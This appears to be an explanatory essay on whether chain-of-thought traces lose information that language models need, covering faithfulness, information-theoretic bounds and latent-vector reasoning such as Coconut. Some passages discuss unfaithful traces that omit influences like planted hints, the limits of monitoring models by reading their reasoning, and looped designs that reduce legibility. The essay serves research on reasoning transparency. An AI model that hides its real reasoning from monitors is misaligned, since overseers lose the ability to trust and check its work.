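# Does Writing Out Reasoning Lose Information a Language Model Needs for Its Answer?

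## How a model writes out its reasoning, and what can go missing

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many such models write intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer a question, and the flagship models of three leading developers now do so by default, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. These steps raise accuracy on problems that take several operations, and people can inspect them when they want to know where an answer came from. The steps are less useful for both purposes if they leave out a detail the answer depends on. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because a detail can go missing in more than one way and they have tested for different ones.

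### Tokens, layers and attention

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that each adjust it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model used in many experiments on this subject, has 32 layers. The vector at one token position in one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then takes the most likely token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs again. Each run produces one token, so writing 200 tokens of reasoning takes 200 runs.

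Positions exchange information through attention. In each layer, every position computes weights only for itself and earlier positions, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to its own vector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Position i has a query vector q_i, and each position j up to i has a key k_j and a value v_j. The weights on the values are the products q_i · k_j, rescaled so that they are positive and sum to one. Because the question is at the start of the text, every position in the reasoning and the answer can normally draw on the question itself as well as the reasoning written so far.

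The order of the layers limits this. Attention in each layer reads other positions at that same layer. If the model computes a result in layer 25 at one position, later positions can use it only from that layer upwards, with few layers left to process it. To run a result through all the layers again, the model has to write it out as tokens, because only tokens enter at the first layer.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset the person may add one word to the board. Real models do store hidden states between runs to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute every stored value from the tokens, so the stored states add no information. A reader of the words can still miss something the model has to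 work with, because the recomputed states can contain a conclusion that the model never put into words, and later positions can attend to it.

### Why written steps help

Writing out reasoning is usually called chain of thought, a term from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. The text of those steps is also called a trace. Wei and colleagues put worked examples before each question and compared examples that included the steps with examples that gave only the answers. The version without steps is called direct answering. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly, but with steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

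On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, writing out the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models of 2022. Models well under 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gained nothing and often wrote fluent nonsense. Smaller models now benefit too. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) measured gains of 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The same models gained only 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge. As problems needed more steps in sequence, accuracy fell when the models answered directly but hardly changed when they wrote out their reasoning. Kurtulush acknowledges that the high scores for direct answers on the knowledge tests may partly reflect questions that were in the models' training data.

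Li and colleagues explain this pattern theoretically. A model that answers directly can carry out only as many operations in sequence as its layers allow, however long the problem is. Each token a model writes lets it pass through its layers again. They proved that a model of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can, whereas without the steps it can solve only problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. When they trained models to compose a long series of permutations, where each result depends on the one before, shallow models succeeded if they wrote out steps, while models without steps needed many layers or failed.

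The training data also offers an explanation for why writing out reasoning helps. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) observe in *Why think step by step?* that reasoning helps even though it brings in no new facts about the world. In their example, a model is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages mention France and an oceanic climate together, so the model does better if it first writes "Paris". Prystawski and colleagues trained models on artificial data about 100 linked variables and found that intermediate steps helped only when closely related variables appeared together in the training samples.

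On both accounts, a written step helps by putting a needed intermediate result where the next run can use it. An experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this. They had models write a row of dots as long as the required equation, which provides the extra runs without any content, and accuracy stayed near that of direct answering. Reasoning placed after the answer did not help either. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that models with suitable training did improve with meaningless filler tokens on certain problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel. The extra computation can therefore sometimes help even when the tokens carry no information.

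### The damaged crates

Suppose a shop receives three deliveries, of 12, 9 and 15 crates, and three crates in the second delivery are damaged. The shop pays 4 for each undamaged crate. There are 12 + 6 + 15 = 33 undamaged crates, so it owes 132.

A model writes "12 + 9 + 15 = 36 crates, at 4 each" and answers 144, leaving out the damage mentioned in the question. The model could still read the question when it wrote "144", and rereading it would have been enough to correct the omission. The trace alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may never have registered the damage, or it may have registered it in its hidden states but failed to apply it. Having written 36, it may also have become more likely to use that figure in the next step.

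A model can fail to use text that it can still read. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave small models a long list of keys, each paired with a random string, and asked for the string that belonged to one key. With texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 80.6% of the time, but only 27.1% of the time when it first had to solve a mathematics problem to find out which key to look up. The researchers then took cases in which the model had solved the problem correctly, interrupted it at the point of looking up the string, and supplied the right key and the start of the right line. The model still copied the string correctly only 40.7% of the time, with the whole list in view. The researchers suspect that the reasoning tokens act as distractors. Qwen3-8B, which has a built-in reasoning mode, dropped less, from 72.9% to 53.4%. Copying a random string from a huge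 list is much harder than noticing three damaged crates, and these models are small by current standards, so the size of the drop is probably a poor guide to short word problems.

Attention weights give mixed evidence about which of the two applies. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), where reasoning made models worse at obeying stated constraints, the models generally attended less to the words of those constraints while writing the answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compared successes and failures on mathematics tasks and identified too much attention to constraints as a possible cause of failure. These may be different kinds of failure, since a model can break an instruction and still get the sum right. Either way, a low weight on "three are damaged" would be weak evidence that the model ignored it.

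A bookkeeper who is given the same line, "36 crates, at 4 each", but not the question cannot get to 132, because the line doesn't mention the damage. This is true whether or not the model itself took the damage into account. A second model that receives only the trace is in the same position. A bookkeeper who also had the question would catch the mistake in seconds.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a trace, then answer from the trace alone, with the question removed. On GSM8K these models reached 57.1%, against 63.3% for similarly trained models that could still see the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, they reached 55.5% against 68.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they scored slightly higher than the models that could see the question, 79.9% against 78.6%.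 These models were trained to write traces that work without the question. Ordinary training provides no such incentive, because the model can still see the question when it answers.

In the last version of the example, the model writes "12 + 9 + 15 = 36 crates, at 4 each" and answers 132. That answer is correct, but the written line gives 144. Unless the model reached 132 by luck, it accounted for the three damaged crates without mentioning them. It could have read about them in the question as it produced the answer, or it could have subtracted them earlier, in its hidden states around the word "crates", and used that result. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached the right number by coincidence. A single 132 is therefore weak evidence that the model used the information about damaged crates, but repeated answers of 132 would be hard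 to explain otherwise.

Something similar can happen even when no one trains a model to hide its working. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that learned grade-school mathematics from valid, minimal traces. Right answers went together with valid traces on familiar problems, but not reliably on problems that needed more steps than the training problems. The paper cautions that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid, and the same caution applies to the crates example.

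### Omission and abstraction

A trace can leave out a detail and still account for it. If the model writes "33 payable crates, at 4 each", neither the number 3 nor the word "damaged" appears, but the figure 33 already includes the deduction, so the bookkeeper without the question now gets 132. This is abstraction, which replaces particulars with a more general statement. Writing "36 crates" instead omits the damage, because nothing in it accounts for the three damaged crates.

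Abstraction can also do harm. "Some crates were damaged" keeps the fact but drops the number, so the bookkeeper knows that 144 is too high but cannot correct it. The model can see the question, so it might use the same phrase as a reminder to go back and count. How much detail is enough also depends on the next question. "33 payable crates" is enough to calculate the bill, but not to work out which supplier to complain to.

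Levy and colleagues argue that writing out reasoning inherently involves some selection, because the tokens need to hold only what the next run requires. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers two terms at a time and prints only every second term. Each Catalan number depends on all the earlier ones, so the program recomputes the unprinted terms whenever it needs them. It loses nothing, but the printed list is not a full account of the calculation. A harder argument to answer is that text has too little capacity to carry what the hidden states contain. The crate example doesn't test this argument, because "3 damaged" fits easily into a few tokens.

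### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually judge a trace by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave a standard definition, which *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) repeats in a prompt: a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The prompt also includes warnings against two failures, misrepresenting the model's real reasoning and leaving out something that mattered to the answer. The second is a failure of completeness, the degree to which a trace mentions everything that influenced the answer.

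Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish incomplete reasoning traces from unfaithful ones. They argue that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) spreads its computation over many positions and layers, so turning it into a linear account means compressing it and choosing what to include. If a trace omits an influence, such as a hint that researchers planted in the question, it is in their view incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

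The crate example shows why the distinction is useful. When the model answers 144, its trace may be both faithful and complete even though the answer is wrong, because the model left the damage out of the sum and the text shows that. The trace that ends in 132 is harder to judge because two different processes could produce the same text. The model may have added up to 36 and subtracted three at the end without writing that step down, in which case the trace is faithful but incomplete. Or it may have had 33 from the start and never used the written 36, in which case the trace misdescribes what happened.

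Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, count completeness as a part of faithfulness. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who has the trace is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that someone who has the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. (I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.)
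- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The trace that ends in 132 fails on completeness because it doesn't explain the answer, while the prompt does. Jia and colleagues are concerned with people who monitor models by reading traces. For that purpose, an influence missing from the trace is a failure, whatever it is called. Zaman and Srivastava's separate terms are more useful for asking whether writing out reasoning loses information the model needs for its answer, because a model can leave a lot out of its trace without losing any of that information.

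### Three kinds of test

The simplest experiment gives a model the same problems with and without written reasoning. If the model got many sums like the crates right directly and wrong after reasoning, then writing did harm, although we couldn't tell from the comparison whether it lost a detail or made an arithmetical slip. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from writing out reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They told 29 models to show no working under any circumstances, and the models still ran past 16 tokens about a third of the time. (Not all of those long answers contained reasoning, but on mathematics most did.) Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced a direct answer by writing its opening for the model and cutting it off 16 tokens later. On a set of competition problems, the commercial model Qwen4-Max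 gained 2.7 points from reasoning when they only requested a direct answer and 16.0 points when they forced one. A small gain can therefore arise because the model reasoned in both conditions, rather than because writing loses about as much as it adds. For the flagship models that no longer let users switch reasoning off, the result depends on how the researcher obtains the direct answer.

Other researchers delete part of a trace, corrupt a number or substitute something meaningless, and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava replace the entire trace with three dots, and if the answer stays the same, they conclude that the trace was not contributing to it. One could also change "36 crates" to "30 crates" in the trace that ends in 132. If the model still answers 132, the written total was not determining the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) says in its overview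 that such experiments have produced evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. The results are harder to interpret because the model can still read the question. It may have relied on the original line when that line was intact, and worked the sum out again from the prompt when the line was corrupted. Measures of this kind can also mislead. Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's access to the trace in two models and found a smaller shift in the model whose traces more often acknowledged a planted hint, which was the reverse of what they expected.

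The third approach changes the hidden states and leaves the words as they are. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers save activations (here, hidden states) from one run of a model, write them over the corresponding ones in another run, and observe the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about the Colosseum, which the model completes with "Rome". When they copy in one hidden state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model completes it with "Paris". Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, apply the method to reasoning. They save the hidden states at each token of a written trace and copy them, one at a time, into a run in which the same model has to answer the same question directly.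 *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows the same procedure, with the model always taking the most likely token, so that any change in the answer must come from the copied state. In the crates example, one would copy the state at "36" from the trace that ended in 144 into a direct run that otherwise gets the sum wrong. If that run now gives 132, the computation contained something useful that the words left out. It is less certain what that was, because the direct run can also read the question, and any disturbance to its hidden states might be enough to make it calculate the answer. To check this, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer.

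## The argument that text is too narrow a channel

Researchers who argue that text has too little capacity for a model's reasoning usually begin by counting bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of N tokens can carry at most log₂ N bits. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits. A hidden state in the same model is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they occupy 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens could carry.

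### Counting bits

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a hidden state of 2,560 numbers can carry about 2,700 times as much information as a token. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which is about communication between models, lists what a hidden state can hold besides the next word: the alternatives to it, their relative probabilities, the importance of different parts of the text, and uncertainty. On this account, all of that is lost when the model picks a single token.

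These figures assume that all 16 bits of every number carry useful information, which is unlikely, but a vector can hold more than a token even if they don't. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a vector as d_eff · log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry information and B is the number of values a reader can distinguish in each. Five coordinates with 16 distinguishable values each would hold 20 bits, which is more than a token holds.

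A trace of two hundred tokens, though, can carry up to 3,400 bits, and the number of damaged crates in a delivery of nine takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A narrow channel loses a detail only if the model stops writing before it has fully expressed it, or if the useful content doesn't divide into pieces that words can express.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, make the argument for whole traces. They call written reasoning a "lossy compression" of the underlying thought process. Let x be the question, C a written chain of N tokens, and R the state of the reasoning behind a complete solution. Then

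I(R; C | x) ≤ H(C | x) ≤ N · log₂|V|

where H is entropy (uncertainty in bits) and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Nobody can recover more about R from the text than N tokens can hold, and real text holds less, because grammar and meaning rule out most sequences of tokens. If the model keeps its T steps as vectors instead, with g vectors per step, d numbers per vector and B_eff reliable bits per number, the ceiling is T · g · d · B_eff. For six written steps of 20 tokens, the ceiling is about 2,000 bits. Six vectors of 4,096 numbers reach 24,576 even with one reliable bit per number.

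But a limit on what text can carry implies a loss only if R exceeds that limit, and Chen and colleagues don't measure R, which is an idealised quantity. They also warn that vectors may carry noise or spurious correlations. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an enlarged version of GSM8K. It scored 43.1% with written steps, at best 39.1% with vectors in place of the steps, and 18.7% with neither. Vectors like these are hard to train, so the scores are weak evidence about what vectors could hold.

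### From lost information to errors

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, try to derive a rate of error from lost information. They describe a model's reasoning as a series of hidden thoughts t₁, t₂, t₃, and the written steps r₁, r₂, r₃ as shadows of those thoughts, an image taken from Plato's allegory of the cave. For "Calculate 3x + 2y", the thoughts would be to calculate 3x, calculate 2y and add the results. The same thoughts can be worded in many ways, and they hold that no written step fully captures the thought behind it.

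Suppose that at some step the model could be having any of 16 thoughts, all equally likely. Someone who hasn't read the step faces H(t) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. If the text rules out twelve of the thoughts, it has supplied I(t; r) = 2 bits of mutual information, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Gan and colleagues define this remainder as the information loss at step l:

H(t_l | r_l) = H(t_l) − I(t_l; r_l)

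They then add up the losses of all the earlier steps and call the total the snowball error:

H_{<l}(t | r) = H(t₁ | r₁) + … + H(t_{l−1} | r_{l−1})

After five steps that each lose 2 bits, the total is 10 bits.

The link to errors is Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how well anyone can guess one thing from another. Someone reads r_l and guesses the thought behind it, and P(e_l) is the probability that the guess is wrong. Part of the remaining uncertainty is whether the guess is wrong at all. This part, H_b, is at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, the true thought is one of the other 15, which adds at most log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits, but only in the fraction P(e_l) of cases. With |T_l| for the number of possible thoughts, this gives

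H(t_l | r_l) ≤ H_b + P(e_l) · log₂(|T_l| − 1)

With 2 bits of uncertainty left, the error is therefore at least (2 − 1) / 3.91, or about 26%, however clever the guesser.

That calculation sets H_b at its maximum. Solving the inequality exactly gives a lower bound of about 29%, which is the error rate when one thought has a 71% probability and the other 15 share the rest equally. In the example, where four thoughts remain equally likely, a guess would be wrong 75% of the time, so the bound can be far below the true error rate.

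To bring in the accumulated loss, Gan and colleagues prove a lemma that step l loses at least as much as the earlier steps lost on average. They can then put that average into the bound:

P(e_l) ≥ [H_{<l}(t | r) / (l − 1) − H_b] / log₂(|T_l| − 1)

The formula divides the total loss by the number of steps, so accumulation alone does not raise the bound. If every step loses 2 bits, the average stays at 2 and the bound stays at 26%, however long the trace is. The bound rises only if later steps lose more than earlier ones.

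The lemma comes close to assuming that they do. Its proof requires the mutual information between thought and text to fall with each step, and each thought to have at least the average entropy of the thoughts before it. Gan and colleagues justify the second requirement by saying that the model keeps introducing new information. It isn't obvious why the mutual information should fall. In the crates problem, the last step, "33 × 4 = 132", is if anything more explicit than the ones before it. An "error" in this theorem is also a reader's failure to identify the thought, so a vague line could produce an error even when the model gets the sum right.

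Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, assume that every correct step adds information about the final answer. To estimate how much, they train a second model to predict the answer from the steps so far and measure how much each new step improves the prediction. If the task is to find z = 2(u + v) with u = 12 and v = 13, writing "u + v = 25" should make 50 easier to predict. Once the reasoning reaches an operation that the first model never learned, the gain should drop to zero and stay there. This is compatible with the view of Gan and colleagues, who are concerned with how much information the text carries about the thought rather than about the answer. A trace could capture less and less of each thought and still lead steadily to the right answer.

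Gan and colleagues looked for snowball errors on GSM8K with three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered every question ten times. A larger model rewrote the reference solution ten times, and the researchers used these rewrites in place of the hidden thoughts. They estimated how strongly the answers and the rewrites depended on each other with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a substitute for mutual information, and adjusted for length to get a figure per token. That figure fell almost exponentially as answers got longer. The quality scores that a separate model gave the answers also fell. The pattern also appeared in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On a set of harder problems, it held within each of five difficulty levels, so the tendency of hard questions to get long answers doesn't fully explain it.

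The test compares the model's text with a reference solution rather than with the model's own thought. If a model thinks that 12 + 9 + 15 = 36 crates are payable and writes exactly that, its text has lost nothing, but it will match the reference solution poorly. A correct solution by an unusual route may also match poorly. The test comes closer to measuring how far long answers depart from the reference solution, which ordinary mistakes could explain. Adjusting for length is also a problem, because an answer twice as long with the same total dependence would get half the score per token. Finally, the researchers compared whole answers of different lengths, whereas the lemma is about early and late steps within one answer.

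### Why the model itself may lose nothing

H(t | r) is the uncertainty of someone who has only the written step. The model also has the question, the earlier steps and its own fixed weights, so it could recompute every hidden state from the tokens, as Levy and colleagues point out. The one random event in the process is the choice of each token, and the text records that choice. For the model itself, then,

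H(hidden states | question, trace) = 0

and Fano's inequality no longer implies any error. This is the main objection to the capacity argument.

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write the same text after their stored keys and values are deleted. They had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, recompute everything and write 30 tokens, always taking the most likely one. Every token was the same as before. They acknowledge that this result is implicit in how transformers work, so there is little reason to expect larger models of the same type to differ.

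The objection also weakens the argument from capacity. A 60-token crates problem contains at most about 1,000 bits, so a hidden state computed from it cannot contain more, whatever its capacity. Filling all 65,536 bits of that capacity would take about 3,900 tokens of completely unpredictable text. A different reader could not recover the alternatives and probabilities that *Beyond tokens* counts as lost, but the same model can recompute them from the same text.

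The model also gets more than 17 bits from each earlier position, because attention reads the keys and values stored there at every layer. Qasim and colleagues report that these take up 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. That is about 1.1 million bits, compared with fewer than 20 for the token itself.

All of this applies only to a reader with the same weights and the whole text. A model with different weights would compute different hidden states from the same words, and a person would compute none. For these readers, the relevant loss is still the one Gan and colleagues define, though their experiment doesn't measure it.

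### Getting results back to the lower layers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, accept that the stored keys and values preserve unwritten computation, but describe it as "depth-frozen", because later positions can use a state only in the layers above the one that produced it, and can't use the top layer's output. Only the token, which carries about 17 bits, returns to the bottom of the network.

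One token can carry a result from the model's upper layers if that result is a single number, such as 33 payable crates. Four half-finished approaches to a problem would be harder to pass on, since the model would have to write them out one after another, compute them again later or drop some. Patching experiments on traces that end in wrong answers test for unwritten results of this kind.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on how much a model can do before it has to write. They break a network's calculation down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, and count the longest sequence in which every operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B they get an upper bound of

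11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, because attention processes all the positions in parallel. Writing a token and running again makes a whole new sequence of up to that length available. So a calculation that needs many more steps in a row than this has to pass through the text at some point, and whatever it needs from one stretch to the next has to be in the tokens or be something the model can work out again from them. The figures are ceilings derived from the architecture, and models probably get much less useful reasoning out of each run.

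Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) refine the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* by specifying which outputs count as readable text. They find that across models with public weights, opaque serial depth largely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

Developers can loosen this limit by changing a model's design, and OpenAI has already done so. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes how part of Astra's network uses a looped design, which runs some layers repeatedly on their own results before the model writes anything. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had restricted the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models is "within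 a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can do more computation between tokens than a model without loops, but it still has to write out long calculations.

### Information that is present but not usable

Shannon's mutual information doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

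Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. Let V (here not the vocabulary) be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise, −log f[x](y), of the best predictor f in V when it has X and has to predict Y. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same thing without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If there are 16 equally likely plans and a message identifies the right one, the mutual information between the message and the plan is 4 bits, whether the message is encrypted or in plain text. For a reader who can't break the cipher, the usable information is 0 bits before decryption and 4 bits after. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's.

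Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem about Shannon information, no calculation on X can increase the information X contains about Y. A calculation can increase usable information, though, as decryption does by making a message readable. Writing "12 + 6 + 15 = 33" is also a calculation on the crates question. It adds nothing that the question didn't already determine, but it makes the answer, 132, easier to reach in a single pass through the layers. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' observation that reasoning helps without bringing in new facts.

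A model can also lose a detail in practice while losing nothing in the strict sense. The hidden states may follow from the text, but recomputing them puts each one back in the same layer as before, so a result that arrived too late for the lower layers to use will arrive too late again. The distinction also weakens the case for hidden states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high total information about something but low usable information if it encodes it in a highly nonlinear form. The next layer may therefore be unable to use some of what a hidden state contains.

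Xu and colleagues require that a reader always be free to ignore X, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A trained model is one fixed predictor, so it has no such guarantee. A misleading "36 crates" may make it more likely to answer 144 when it would have done better without the line. In Whitecross and Rahimi's tests, models' accuracy at looking up a string collapsed after a reasoning problem, even though the whole list was still in the text.

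Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on how much the route back to the lower layers matters. They built models that combine each new token with the top-layer hidden state from the previous position and feed the result into the bottom layer, whereas Coconut feeds hidden states back in place of written tokens. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to the layers in between. Each block of layers receives the previous position's outputs from its own level and above, but not from lower levels, which it can already access through ordinary attention.

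Wang and colleagues' models have one billion parameters. After instruction tuning, the model trained on 200 billion tokens scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off and 67.9% with it on. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens scored 62.9%. With 400 billion tokens, the feedback raised the score from 67.9% to 71.0%, while the ordinary model scored 68.4%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the feedback raised the score of the model trained on 200 billion tokens by 1.8 points and lowered the score of the one trained on 400 billion by 0.6. The models with feedback needed 28% more computation in training, which may explain part of their lead over the ordinary models.

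The hidden state that these models feed back contains nothing that the text doesn't determine. The researchers showed this by reconstructing the stored keys and values of four solutions from the tokens alone. After three passes over the text, the reconstruction was within about 1.2% of the originals, close to the hardware's rounding error, and led to the same next-token prediction at 99.88% of positions. The three-point gain on GSM8K therefore probably comes from giving the lower layers information they could not otherwise use in time, rather than from saving information that the text had lost. The gain is also small for so much extra capacity, at least in models of this size. Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote shorter solutions with the feedback on, as expected if they no longer had to spell out every intermediate result. After tuning, the difference shrank, perhaps because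 the worked examples used for tuning came from ordinary models that had to write everything down.

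## Replacing written steps with continuous vectors

If words discard information that a model needs, a model that reasons without them should do better. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built such a model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Many later tests of the idea start from their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought").

### How Coconut works

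Normally, a model's next input is the token it has just written. Coconut instead feeds the last layer's hidden state directly back in as the next input, and Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used this way a continuous thought. A special token after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to words after a fixed number of vectors.

There are no examples of good continuous thoughts to train on, so the researchers started with written solutions and replaced the steps in stages. The model first learned to write every step. Continuous thoughts then replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, two vectors replaced each step, and the finished model used six. At every stage, the model was trained only to predict the remaining text, so the vectors didn't have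 to encode the steps they replaced as long as they made that text easier to predict.

### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues expected continuous vectors to help most on problems that involve search. Suppose a model is told that Alex is a lempus and a grimpus, that every lempus is a yumpus, that every grimpus is a rorpus, and that every rorpus is a bompus. It has to work out whether Alex is a bompus or a rempus. A model that writes one fact at a time has to start with either "Alex is a lempus" or "Alex is a grimpus" before working out which one leads to the answer. If it starts with lempus, it gets to yumpus and has no rule to apply next. With vectors, the model could give some weight to both, move on to yumpus and rorpus together, and drop yumpus when no rule continues from it. This is breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time.

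The researchers made a set of puzzles like this, called ProsQA, with more branches and up to six steps. In one, Alex belonged to four categories. A model they had trained to write its steps reached a dead end and made up a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus", to continue. Coconut solved the puzzle with two continuous thoughts. To find out what the vectors contained, the researchers made Coconut switch to words early. After one vector, lempus was the most likely of the four categories, with a probability of 0.33. After two, rorpus had a probability of 0.87. Rorpus follows from grimpus, so the model had not simply continued from the category it first ranked highest.

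That is weaker evidence of search than it looks, because an ordinary model's probabilities are also spread over several options just before it writes a token. A written step can also include more than one branch, as in "Alex is a lempus or a grimpus", with only a few more tokens. The model that wrote out its steps probably kept to one branch because the solutions it had learned from follow a single path.

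*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) tested directly whether models hold several paths at once. Only models trained from scratch showed signs of it. In models that first learned ordinary language and then learned to use vectors, as Coconut does, the paths collapsed into one or went unused. Coconut still reached 99% on ProsQA in these experiments, against 85.3% for written steps, but this result comes from a single training run. If vectors held several paths, training on several valid solutions to each question should help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which such training helped neither Coconut nor CODI, a method that trains vectors to have the same effect on the answer as a written solution.

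### Where Coconut won and lost

Hao and colleagues compared methods on GSM8K, ProsQA and ProntoQA, an easier set of logic puzzles. The base model in every case was GPT-2. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Direct answering | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Staged training, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
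| Staged training, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut beat written steps by 19.5 points on ProsQA and lost by 8.8 on GSM8K. The last two rows show that the vectors contributed little to the ProsQA win. A pause token is the same input every time, so it gives the model another position to compute at but doesn't feed any output from the top of the network back in. On ProsQA, models with pause tokens came within half a point of Coconut, and models with nothing in place of the written steps came within two. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the staged training. On GSM8K the vectors did help, since Coconut scored ten points higher than models with pause tokens, though still lower than models with written steps.

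The ProsQA result counts against written reasoning in one respect, because GPT-2 could evidently learn to solve these puzzles within its own layers and did worse when it learned to write out a path. But the puzzle stayed in the model's context throughout, and the written facts were short and exact. The model therefore more likely did worse because it had learned to choose a branch early and keep following it than because writing lost information.

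Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain the defeat on GSM8K with an argument that turns the case against words around. Picking a token throws away everything in the hidden state that didn't affect the choice, including small errors. If a model's state is slightly off but "33" is still the likeliest token, the next step starts from exactly 33. A continuous thought passes the error on. After M steps, they calculate, the expected squared error is

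(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²) · dσ²

where d is the number of coordinates in the vector, σ² is the noise that each step adds to each coordinate, and L is the factor by which a step stretches errors that are already there. After six steps, the error is about 3.8 times the noise of a single step if each step shrinks old errors by a tenth, and about 10.2 times if each step stretches them by a tenth.

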